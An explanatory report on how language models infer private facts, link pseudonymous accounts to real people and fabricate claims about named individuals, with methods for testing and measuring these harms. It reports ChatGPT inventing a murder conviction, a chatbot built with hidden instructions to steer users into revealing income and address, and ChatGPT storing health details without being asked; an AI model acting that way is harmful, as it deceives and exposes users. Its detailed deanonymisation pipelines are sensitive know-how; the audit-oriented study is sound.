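# Profiling and Synthetic Misinformation by Language Models: Identifying, Measuring and Reducing the Harm

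## The two harms and the terms needed to discuss them

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue or respond to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. A model can work out private facts about someone from ordinary writing, which makes it easy to profile a stranger. It can also produce false statements, by mistake or because someone asked for them, and some of those statements are about real, named people.

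Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-4 a forum-style comment about an intersection where the writer always got stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment named no place, but GPT-4 correctly inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, a city known for hook turns.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. ChatGPT said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children and was serving 21 years in prison, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a notice from noyb, the privacy organisation that took up his complaint. ChatGPT had invented the crime, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

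### How a model arrives at an answer

A model splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one of the likely candidates, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Developers train their models further to give useful replies, and newer systems write out intermediate reasoning first, but they still generate text one token at a time. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to the risks of generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that this kind of prediction can produce accurate text but also false or inconsistent text, because the model approximates the statistics of its training data.

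A model's output depends on three bodies of text. The first is the training data, which shapes the model's internal numbers. They mostly store general patterns, such as that "hook turn" and "Melbourne" tend to occur together, and occasionally whole passages that the model can reproduce, which researchers call memorisation. The second is the text the user supplies, which includes the question, earlier messages and anything pasted in. Many systems also use a third, documents that the system fetches, usually from the web, and gives to the model with the question. This is called retrieval.

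Anyone investigating a harmful answer needs to know whether the model leaked a memorised record or inferred the information, because the remedies differ. A model can leak a record only if the record was in its training data, as Staab and colleagues point out, whereas it can draw inferences from any text it is given. Deleting a person's records from the training data may therefore stop a leak, but it would not prevent the Melbourne inference, which needed one sentence from the writer and some general knowledge of traffic rules.

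Retrieval can reduce false claims about people, but it may also introduce them. Once OpenAI had ChatGPT search the web for people it was asked about, the murder story about Holmen stopped appearing, though noyb argues that the false data may remain inside the model. James Keene, an author and television producer, alleges that in May 2025 one of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results, included a claim that he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his contention that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. The allegation is unproven. If it is true, the citation made a claim look credible when its source did not support it, and readers could have discovered this only by opening the page.

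### Profiles, personal data and false content

A profile is a set of stated or inferred facts about one person, compiled to describe, predict or target that person. Attribute inference, the step that produced "Melbourne", is working out an unstated fact about a person, such as age or city, from what that person wrote or saw.

Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identifiable indirectly, for example through location data or an online identifier. The article defines profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data to assess something about a person. This includes analysing or predicting someone's health, finances, job performance, behaviour, reliability, tastes, interests or whereabouts.

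Under the GDPR, profiling is an automated activity. Someone who compiles a profile of a stranger by reading their posts and taking notes by hand is not profiling in this sense. If a language model processes the same posts and the stranger is identifiable, the definition fits. The threshold for "identifiable" is lower than most people expect. Staab and colleagues cite a 2002 finding that a few attributes, such as location, gender and date of birth, are enough to single out half of the US population.

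The definition of personal data also covers false information. noyb relies on this when it argues that the murder story is inaccurate personal data and therefore breaches the GDPR's accuracy principle.

The EU's definition of personal data has been under negotiation. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments unveiled in November 2025, would have established that data is not necessarily personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing wording, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its position. A narrower definition could exclude inferences about pseudonymous accounts.

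Usage of the terms for false content varies. A fabrication is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Most people call this a "hallucination", but NIST prefers "confabulation", noting complaints that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human traits to software. Synthetic misinformation is false or misleading content generated by a model, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. NIST uses "misinformation" only for content that is unintentionally false or misleading, so a count based on its definition excludes propaganda that the broader definition includes. A fabrication can also become disinformation, as when a model invents a criminal conviction and a rival of the person named spreads the claim knowing it is false.

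### Why a true statement can be the harmful one

Misinformation harms people because it is false, while a correct profile can harm them because it is accurate. For example, a stalker could learn which town someone lives in, or an employer could correctly guess that someone is pregnant. Publishing a correction helps Holmen, but it is useless to someone whose illness a model has correctly inferred, and a public denial would only draw attention to the illness. Making models more accurate reduces fabrication but also makes profiles more exact, so a developer's report of fewer errors gives no reassurance about privacy.

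A wrong profile can do both kinds of harm at once. The Holmen answer falsely described him as a murderer, and its true details identified him and made the story easier to believe. Even when a profile is entirely wrong, someone can lose a job or be refused a loan if the person deciding believes it. NIST therefore counts inferences as a privacy risk whether or not they are accurate.

### A grid for identifying harms

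An organisation can sort these harms in its own systems by source and by victim. Three terms describe the source. "Model error" means that the output is unintentionally wrong. "Ordinary use" means that the model does what a well-meaning user asked and harm still results. "Deliberate misuse" means that a person uses the model intending to deceive, expose or exploit someone.

| Who is hurt | Model error | Ordinary use | Deliberate misuse |
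|---|---|---|---|
| The user | A wrong answer about chest pain leads someone to put off seeing a doctor | A reply on a shared screen mentions an illness inferred from earlier chats | A chatbot with hidden instructions steers the talk towards the user's income and address |
| A third person | An answer names an innocent man as a murderer | A landlord asks for a summary of an applicant's posts and learns of a pregnancy | A stalker has a model work out a target's town from forum comments |
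| An organisation | A chatbot states that a restaurant has closed, and customers stay away | A recruiter's summaries of applicants include guessed ages, and the firm faces a discrimination claim | A fraudster profiles a finance clerk and writes an email that persuades the clerk to pay a false invoice |
| The public | Many voters receive the same wrong registration deadline | Patients abandon open health forums because any curious reader can have a model guess who they are | A political group fills social media with invented news reports |

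Several of these cells already have matching lawsuits. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. For the third-person row, Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements. The chatbot with hidden instructions comes from an experiment in which Staab and colleagues built one and tested it in simulated conversations.

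One incident can belong in more than one cell. The false invoice hurts the clerk as well as the firm. If a newspaper reprints a fabricated conviction in good faith, model error and ordinary use have both contributed. Both are worth recording because either a fix to the model or a fact-checking rule at the newspaper would have prevented the reprint.

The grid resembles earlier classifications of risk. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), written before ChatGPT existed, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues listed 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxicity; information hazards; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and automation, access and environmental harms. They listed correct inference of private facts as an information hazard two years before Staab and colleagues measured it. Staab and colleagues knew of no earlier study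 of that risk in pretrained models. Weidinger and colleagues put disinformation, targeted fraud and illegitimate surveillance under malicious uses, so profiling appears in two of their areas, depending on whether anyone intends harm. They also traced risks to a point of origin because the origin may indicate where to intervene, though they warned that it is an imperfect guide. The source axis of the grid rests on the same reasoning. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of many such taxonomies, used a later version of their scheme as its starting framework.

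*GenAI Against Humanity* (Ferrara, 2023) presents a matrix of four types of harm and three malicious goals (deception, propaganda and dishonesty). The matrix adds detail to the right-hand column of the grid but does not cover Holmen's case, because nobody set out to defame him.

Organisations are more likely to meet the twelve categories of NIST. Five of them bear directly on profiling and false content:

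- Confabulation is confidently stated false content.
- Data Privacy includes leaks, deanonymisation (linking a nameless account or text to a person) and inferred facts.
- Information Integrity deals with false content at scale, deliberate or otherwise.
- Human-AI Configuration includes excessive reliance on a system's output.
- Information Security takes in phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain money or access.

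The other seven are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons information; dangerous, violent or hateful content; environmental impacts; harmful bias or homogenisation; intellectual property; obscene, degrading or abusive content; and problems with third-party components. In a footnote NIST suggests grouping the twelve into malfunction, human misuse and risks to society at large, and it puts Data Privacy in all three groups. The grid also lists profiling under both ordinary use and deliberate misuse. An organisation that treats privacy only as a misuse risk will miss profiling in ordinary use, such as by the landlord and the recruiter.

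### From output to harm

A bad output becomes a harm when someone sees it, believes it or acts on it, and which of these is required depends on the content. A correctly inferred secret can do harm as soon as the wrong person sees it. A false statement usually has to be believed first, and most of the damage comes when someone acts on that belief. NIST gives the example of an invented detail in a patient summary that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

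The Holmen case illustrates the distinction between harm that has occurred and harm that might occur. Holmen saw the answer himself, and BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that he considers it damaging and most fears that somebody might read it and believe it. His distress has already occurred, but damage to his reputation is still only a possibility, as neither noyb's notice nor the BBC's account names a third person who believed the story. Legal liability may not depend on anyone believing it, since noyb maintains that the GDPR applies to data held inside a system as much as to data shown to users.

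It is easier to establish how often people read model outputs than how often they believe them. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a survey across six countries in which 51% of respondents used AI systems weekly and 57% had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine during the previous week. Of those who used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. People who distrust chatbots presumably ask them fewer questions, so the 75% figure cannot be applied to everyone who sees a search summary. Trusting AI answers in general also does not mean believing a particular falsehood. Still, the figures make it unsafe to assume that users will discount what they read.

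An agent is a language model that can take actions over many steps, such as searching the web or publishing text. It can act on a false statement before any person has read it. In the same survey, 14% of respondents had used an agent for a real task in the previous week.

### Precision, recall and base rate

Claims about how well a model profiles people, or how well a filter catches false statements, depend on three quantities. Precision is the share of guesses that are correct. Recall is the share of findable cases that the model or filter correctly identifies. The base rate is how common the thing being sought is in the group examined.

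Suppose a tool looks for forum users who live in Melbourne. It picks out 90% of those who do and wrongly picks out 5% of those who don't. The invented counts below show the tool's results on two forums.

| | General forum | Melbourne forum |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Users who live in Melbourne | 100 | 5,000 |
| Base rate | 1% | 50% |
| Residents picked out | 90 | 4,500 |
| Others picked out by mistake | 495 | 250 |
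| Recall | 90 / 100 = 90% | 4,500 / 5,000 = 90% |
| Precision | 90 / 585 = 15% | 4,500 / 4,750 = 95% |

The tool is the same in both columns, yet on the general forum about five of every six people it picks out live somewhere else. This happens with any detector when the trait is rare. Even a 5% error rate among 9,900 non-residents produces 495 false matches, compared with 90 correct ones.

Published accuracy figures depend on how the test data were chosen. Staab and colleagues reported that the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, but they drew their comments from forums likely to contain personal details and scored the models on attributes that human labellers could identify. An investigator who ran the same model on a random set of accounts, and required a guess for each, should expect a smaller share of correct guesses. Abstention, meaning that the model declines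 to guess, can raise precision but lower recall.

Recall matters more than precision to people with something to hide, because it is the chance that the tool finds them. The main danger to everyone else is a wrong guess, which is more likely when precision is low. On the general forum, the tool placed 495 people in the wrong city.

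## Testing what a model can infer about a person from text

Ordinary writing contains many kinds of clues like the hook turn that showed that a writer was in Melbourne. Spelling and dialect point to a country, and place names or local dishes point to a city. A routine, such as finishing a shift at six in the morning, suggests a type of job. Life events such as leaving school, marrying or retiring suggest an age, since they tend to happen at certain times of life. A model can combine all of these clues when it reads a stranger's posts.

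A few such facts leave surprisingly few candidates. Suppose a model infers that a writer lives in a city of 500,000, belongs to an age band that holds 10% of the residents, has a job that 0.5% of them do, and is a woman. The number of people who fit is

500,000 × 0.10 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 125.

This multiplication assumes that the traits are independent in the population, so that the job is equally common at every age and half the people who do it are women. This is rarely true of real jobs. If women hold 90% of these jobs, 225 women fit the description but only 25 men do, so a man in the same job would be far easier to single out.

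The 125 people include the writer only if all four guesses, including the city, are right. If any guess is wrong, the list of candidates still looks plausible but the writer is not on it. If each guess is right 85% of the time, all four are right about 52% of the time (0.85⁴). That figure also assumes that errors are independent, but they probably cluster, because every attribute is hard to infer for someone who reveals little. Without that assumption, the chance could be between 40%, if no two errors fall on the same person, and 85%, if they always do.

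### Telling inference from memory

Text scraped from the web for training contains millions of instances of personal information, according to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), and prompts can make a model reproduce some of it. In a memorisation test, an auditor asks the model for a specific record, while in an inference test the auditor gives it a text and asks about the writer. Auditors need both tests because a model can pass one and fail the other.

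Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested memorisation in several ways. They gave a model the text that came just before an email address or phone number in its training data and let it continue. They gave it a person's name and asked for the address. They also made generic requests that named no one, such as for a list of personal email addresses.

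The auditor then has to check the answers against the training data, because a model asked for an email address will almost always produce something that looks like one. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model GPT-J-6B received a blank email header 5,000 times. Its replies contained an average of 374 different addresses, over three runs, that appeared in the emails from the company Enron in its training data.

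Even when a model's output is verified to match a real record, the model may have guessed it. Anyone who knows that Anna Berg works at a firm whose addresses follow the pattern firstname.lastname can write hers without having seen it, and so can a model. Luo and colleagues therefore measured the overlap between each prompt and the record it was meant to elicit, on a scale from 0 to 1. Given the text preceding each email address, their largest model reproduced about 1% of the addresses. The overlap averaged 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for the rest. For many of the phone numbers it reproduced, the prompt contained a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When they excluded prompts with a high overlap, recall fell to almost zero in all 32 languages they tested.

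The blank header gave GPT-J no name to copy, so memorisation does happen, but tests that put the person's name in the prompt exaggerate it. Luo and colleagues used open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Earlier work that Staab and colleagues cite found that larger models memorise more, so the near-zero rate may not hold for today's leading systems. Outsiders cannot search those systems' training data, but an auditor can compare a model's success on people whose details were once public with its success on people whose details were never public.

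A test of inference needs text the model has not seen, by a writer it does not know. Staab and colleagues checked the Reddit comments in their test for memorised passages and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. Other researchers use only posts written after the model's training ended. That is no longer enough, because a model can recognise a writer from new text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2, without web access, could name the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, even though the comments were newer than its training data. A model that recognises a writer may remember the writer's age instead of inferring it. Desai and colleagues also found that a model's own rating of how well it knows someone predicts whether it will recognise their writing. A tester can therefore ask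 the model who wrote each text and how familiar that person is, and exclude every writer it knows.

### Choosing the questions and scoring the guesses

The tester first chooses attributes whose exposure would matter in the system under test. Staab and colleagues chose eight: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They asked nine models for their three best guesses at each attribute and measured how often the first guess was right (top-1 accuracy) and how often any of the three was right (top-3 accuracy). GPT-4 was the most accurate model in 2023, with 85.5% top-1 and 95.2% top-3 accuracy.

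Its top-1 accuracy varied widely by attribute:

| Attribute | GPT-4, first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The average of these eight figures is 81%. The published 85.5% is higher because more of the test items were about easy attributes. Before filtering, sex accounted for 311 of the 1,184 labels and income for only 53. Top-3 accuracy is also uninformative for an attribute with two possible values, because three guesses will always include the right one. A report should therefore give results for each attribute, along with the number of people and the number of possible answers.

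Before the run, evaluators also have to decide whether the model picks from a list or answers freely, how close a guess at an age must be, whether "Australia" counts when the answer is "Melbourne", and whether the model may abstain. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) describes a test in which models inferred occupations from 50 tweets per person. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse when the occupational categories were finer.

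An accuracy figure means little without a comparison. The simplest baseline always guesses the most common answer, and a stronger one is a small classifier trained for the task. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson sorted Reddit posts into five age bands. RoBERTa, a classifier trained for the task, was right for 66% of posts, while GPT-4o, which was not, was right for 41%. On gender, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, with 76% against 72%. They tested GPT-4o on only 100 posts, but the gap on age is too large to be due to chance. An organisation that tests only chatbots may underestimate what someone could infer by training a classifier on labelled data.

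Human guessers should see the same material as the model, but they seldom do. The labellers in the Staab study could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine, while the models could do neither, which makes GPT-4's near-human score more impressive. The researchers estimated that the models cost 1/100 as much as the labellers and took 1/240 of the time. These savings matter as much as accuracy because they let one person profile thousands of people.

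### Where the correct answers come from

Staab and colleagues could not ask the 520 Reddit users in their dataset about themselves, so they read the users' 5,814 comments, wrote down what they could infer, and kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" about. Their test therefore measures how often a model agrees with careful readers. If the model and the readers make the same wrong inference, the test counts it as correct.

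Self-reported labels avoid this problem, but some are false because people lie or joke. Yu and colleagues, for example, had to remove Reddit users who gave their age as 99 and talked about Minecraft. People who state their age in public or volunteer for a study may also differ from people who keep such details private, who are often the ones a privacy test is meant to protect.

Synthetic profiles let testers check a model's inferences against known answers without exposing real people. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* presents SynthPAI, a set of more than 7,800 comments written by language models playing invented people on a simulated Reddit. Human judges could barely tell the comments from real ones, and tests of 18 models led to the same conclusions as real data. Researchers can also share SynthPAI freely, whereas Staab and colleagues withheld their Reddit data to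 protect the users. But a model writing as a 40-year-old nurse may choose the clues that another model expects from such a person. The invented histories are also short, with about 26 comments per person, while an active Reddit user may have written hundreds.

People may write differently if they know that a model will profile them, so Yu and colleagues asked for consent twice. More than 250 participants first agreed to try out a new social media site, which the researchers had filled with artificial users. Afterwards the researchers revealed the study's purpose and asked for permission again before any model profiled the participants. Those who agreed saw their own report and rated its accuracy. An organisation could test its own systems this way with staff or customers, provided that they can refuse without any disadvantage.

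### Single prompts and teams of agents

The Staab test gave a model all of a person's comments in one prompt. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the work among four agents in a system called AutoProfiler. One agent plans, a second collects posts in batches of ten, a third extracts personal facts with a confidence score, and the fourth removes contradictions and duplicates. The agents repeat these steps until the planner finds nothing more to infer about the person.

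AutoProfiler can infer facts beyond a fixed list of attributes. From the posts of 250 very active Reddit users, it inferred an average of 86 facts per person with high confidence, including health conditions, debts and past traumas. Fewer than 5% of the users had revealed a direct identifier such as a name, yet four inferred facts were enough to match one user to a single LinkedIn profile. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the inferences and agreed with 85% of those at the lowest confidence level and all of those at the two highest. Like the Staab labels, these checks rely on readers' judgment.

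On SynthPAI, where the answers are known, Du and colleagues found that AutoProfiler was more accurate than a single prompt on every attribute. With GPT-4, for example, AutoProfiler guessed 95% of occupations correctly and the single prompt 74%. Khan, He and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce this advantage in *GraphProfiler*, where they ran both methods on GPT-4o with the same scoring rules. The single prompt scored 88.7% and AutoProfiler 88.3%. The researchers then tested both methods on 208 real Reddit users who had stated their age or sex on their profiles, after removing comments that gave the answer directly. The single prompt was right 92% of the time and AutoProfiler 57%, mainly because AutoProfiler failed to finish on 64 of the users. Most of those users had long histories, and the failure had not shown up on SynthPAI because its histories are short.

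A plain prompt to an ordinary model is therefore a realistic test of what a curious stranger could do, and an auditor can run it without building a team of agents. Khan and colleagues' system traces each guess to the posts behind it. For the real users, the cited posts typically made up about 3% of a user's history, and deleting them reduced the model's success much more than deleting the same number at random. Someone who wants to remain private may have only a few posts to worry about, but would need a tool like this one to find them.

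### Inference from adverts

People can also reveal personal information without writing anything. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the ACM Web Conference 2026, used more than 435,000 Facebook adverts seen by 891 Australian volunteers between 2021 and 2023. A browser plug-in recorded the adverts, and the volunteers filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Facebook chooses adverts partly from what it has inferred about each user, so the adverts reflect those inferences. Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advert, drew conclusions from each browsing session, and combined those conclusions into one profile per person.

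Chen and colleagues compared the results with two ways of guessing from national statistics, mostly the census. One always gave the most common answer in the country, and the other picked answers at random, weighted by how common each was nationally.

| Attribute | Most common national answer | Random draw from national shares | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 36% | 50% | 75% |
| Age (7 bands) | 21% | 15% | 41% |
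| Education | 22% | 27% | 45% |
| Employment | 57% | 47% | 62% |
| Party preference | 3% | 20% | 40% |
| Income (12 bands) | 9% | 8% | 9% |

UNSW Media's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026), the researchers' press article, describes the reconstruction of private attributes as surprisingly accurate. That is fair for age, where the model's guesses were off by less than one band on average. For employment, the model beat the better baseline by only five percentage points. For income, it did not beat the better baseline, although its wrong guesses were somewhat closer to the right band.

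The first column also shows that the volunteers were not typical Australians. The more common gender in the census matched only 36% of them, so always guessing the other gender would have scored 64%. The model scored 11 points higher than that. Testers should always include the most common answer in the sample itself as a baseline.

Chen and colleagues also asked six people to guess personal attributes from 100 browsing sessions. They were right about gender 74% of the time, close to the 76% scored by GPT-5, the best model on that attribute. On education, they were right 34% of the time, compared with 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is rough because the people looked at the images while the models read text descriptions. The practical danger comes from browser extensions such as ad blockers and coupon finders, which already have permission to read the page and could collect adverts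 without raising suspicion.

### Inference from photographs

A street photograph can reveal where someone lives or spends time, even without the location data that phones attach to pictures. Testers score a location guess by its distance from the true coordinates. *VeilLens* (2026) sets thresholds at 0.5 km for a block, 1 km for a street, 5 km for a neighbourhood, 10 km for a city and 100 km for a region, and treats any guess within 10 km as a privacy failure. Its main test uses 500 dashboard-camera images from 18 European cities. A 0.5 km threshold would be more informative about the risk from stalkers, since many people already know which city the target lives in.

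The choice of pictures can distort the result as easily as the choice of texts. *Not Where You Think* (2026) removes the data attached to its test pictures and leaves out famous landmarks, so the model has to reason from ordinary details. Another distortion, which *Where or Who?* (2026) calls photographer leakage, can reverse the ranking of models. The title suggests that some models pick up on who took a picture rather than what it shows. Using a few pictures from each of many photographers should reduce the problem.

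### Profiles that chatbots keep of their users

Chatbots increasingly store notes about their users so that users need not repeat themselves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined such notes from 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their data under the GDPR and donated it. For 96% of the 2,050 entries, the researchers found no request to remember anything, though they searched for words such as "remember" and "save" and may have missed requests phrased differently. By their count, 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the participants. OpenAI's documentation states that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks. GPT-4o classified the entries and matched the human annotators only 74% of the time, so these percentages are approximate.

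Stored notes also change what users later reveal. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users with attributes taken from US census records, each of whom held 80 conversations with a chatbot. With memory on, the chatbot mentioned or assumed earlier facts, and users tended to confirm them or let them pass. By the later conversations, a model could infer more about the users from the chatbot's records than it could with memory off. Wrong entries tended to persist, because a user can correct one only by disclosing the truth. Even when a simulated user declined to discuss health insurance, the refusal moved the next guess towards "not covered". Uninsured users did decline more often, so the guess had some basis, but it would be wrong for an insured person who only wanted privacy.

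A chatbot acting for its user can reveal sensitive facts about them without stating those facts. For example, an assistant booking a hotel for someone with diabetes might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented users, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine tasks such as booking travel. A second model read only the incoming message and the assistant's reply, then guessed what the user might be hiding. The researchers also ran every task without the sensitive notes and subtracted the correct guesses made in those runs. Other inference tests would benefit from the same control.

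When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the sensitive attribute. But in 25% of cases, after the subtraction, at least one of its five sampled replies let the second model guess the attribute in one of three guesses. For Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, this happened in about 16% of cases. A search for forbidden words in the replies would have found almost nothing. The hints were avoidable, because Huang and colleagues counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without acting on the sensitive information.

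### Confident wrong guesses

Inferring personal traits from text relies on generalisations about groups, which fail for people who do not fit them. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old had joked about ice hockey. Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 got between 23% and 35% right, about the same as random guessing, although their average stated confidence was 73% to 88%. DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 90% of trials.

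The list of three possible writers had made the task easier. When Lee removed it and asked for an age, Claude Fable 5 came close to the teenager's true age in only 26% of trials, and the three weakest models never did. Lee used only three texts, chosen because they run against stereotype, so the results cannot show how often such errors happen. In five of the six models, stated confidence was unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers, which shows that it can be worthless as a warning. Du and colleagues had found the opposite for AutoProfiler, but their human checkers read the same posts as the model and may have shared its assumptions.

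Errors of this kind most affect people who are unusual for their group. A platform that used such a guess to decide who gets protections meant for children would treat this 17-year-old as an adult. Asking the model to explain its guesses is a poor safeguard. After Lee revealed the right answers, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, although it had been the least accurate and most confident of the six models.

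A test should include writers who do not fit the stereotype and report their results separately. It should also record the model's confidence in each guess and penalise a confident error more than an abstention. Where people can see their own profiles, their objections help show where the model went wrong. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) lists several reasons why a reader might reject an attribute that a model has inferred from a conversation. The model may have overgeneralised, mistaken a passing task for a lasting trait, or built a strong claim out of several weak clues. For example, a chatbot could record that a user has diabetes because they asked about insulin for a school essay.

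## Testing whether pseudonymous accounts can be linked to real people

Even after a model infers a writer's city, job and age, dozens or hundreds of people may still fit. Deanonymisation links the account to one named person, or to another account run by the same person. Someone who posts under an invented name about an illness or an employer usually fears this link more than any single inferred fact.

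### The protection that cost used to give

Researchers showed long ago that such links were possible. Latanya Sweeney calculated that ZIP code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used a handful of ratings per person to match supposedly anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public IMDb profiles. According to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), pseudonymous accounts still stayed largely safe because an attacker needed either structured data or many hours of skilled work.

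Courts have treated this difficulty as a kind of privacy. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 case in which the EU's highest court made Google remove a newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results, although the notice had been public since it was printed in 1998. US law has a similar idea, called practical obscurity.

Language models have made deanonymization cheap. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, spent less than 50 cents and about four minutes on each attempt to identify an interviewed scientist. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per account. Paleka and colleagues hired three professional investigators at an average of $72 an hour, according to a Russian news account of their study, Antipov (2026), *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*. At that rate,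 one hour of an investigator's time costs as much as 18 to 72 of Lermen and colleagues' attempts.

The investigators and an AI agent answered 88 intrusive questions about seven consenting volunteers. The investigators got 55% right at an average cost of $284 per volunteer, and the agent matched that accuracy for $16. With $70 to spend, the agent got 78% right. Both started with the volunteers' names, so the study tested profiling, not whether they could link pseudonymous accounts to people. The sample was also small. The investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places, so the 18-fold saving applies only to online research.

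### Four stages of matching

Lermen and colleagues tested two systems. One is an agent that reads a description of an account's owner and searches the web for that person. The other compares two collections of profiles in four stages, so a tester can measure what each stage adds.

In the extract stage, a model reads someone's posts and summarises details that might identify them, such as jobs, places, interests and writing habits. Older methods needed a table of ratings or similar data and could not use ordinary prose. In the search stage, software converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the candidates whose embeddings are closest. This is fast enough to compare one account with tens of thousands of others, but the closest candidate is often the wrong person.

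In the reason stage, a model reads a shortlist of 15 or 100 candidates and picks the best match. In some tests, it could also reject them all, and a stronger model then checked its choice. The calibrate stage ranks the proposed matches by confidence, and the attacker keeps only those above a threshold. A stricter threshold raises precision but lowers recall, so the two figures need to be read together. For example, "45% recall at 99% precision" means that with a threshold strict enough to make 99% of the guesses correct, the system found 45% of the people it could have found.

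### Known answers without exposing anyone

A tester needs to know who owns each account, but unmasking anonymous people to find out would cause the harm being studied. Lermen and colleagues avoided this in two ways.

One test used members of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose forum biographies linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model removed the users' names, account handles, personal web addresses and code repositories. It kept employers, universities, hobbies and even colleagues' names, because a web search for any of these would not lead straight to the user. A system then had to match each forum account to the right LinkedIn page.

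The researchers split each person's Reddit history in two and treated the halves as separate accounts. They split it by forum in one dataset and by date in another, where they also discarded a year of comments between the halves so that the system could not simply match remarks about the same news.

### How many people the systems found

The agent correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 and abstained on nearly all the others, which gives a precision of 90%. It identified a smaller share of users in two Reddit groups: 13 of 25 academics, at 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people from a software careers forum, at 90% precision. Many in the careers group had discussed their work without mentioning an employer or a project.

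The four-stage system started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The table shows its recall at three levels of precision.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, adapted from the Netflix work | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With the reason stage added | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

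The reason stage matters most when the attacker wants to be nearly certain. The 45.1% figure is based on about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones, so one or two more high-confidence errors could change it a good deal. In a separate analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% for the full pool at the same precision.

The comparison with the older method also overstates the models' advantage, because that method was designed for film ratings. Lermen and colleagues had to give it a list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages. The older method still performs well on film ratings. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix test by giving each method a few slightly altered ratings and asking which of 1,000 users they came from. With eight ratings, the older method found at least 98% of the users and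 GPT-5 found 99%. With only two, GPT-5 found 79%, the older method 56% to 60%, and Claude 4.5 53%. The models' main advantage is that they work on ordinary writing and need no specially designed algorithm.

Lermen and colleagues also measured how the risk grows as a person writes more. They studied 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films both in the largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They told the system only which films each user had mentioned, when, and how much the user seemed to like them.

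| Films mentioned in both halves | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
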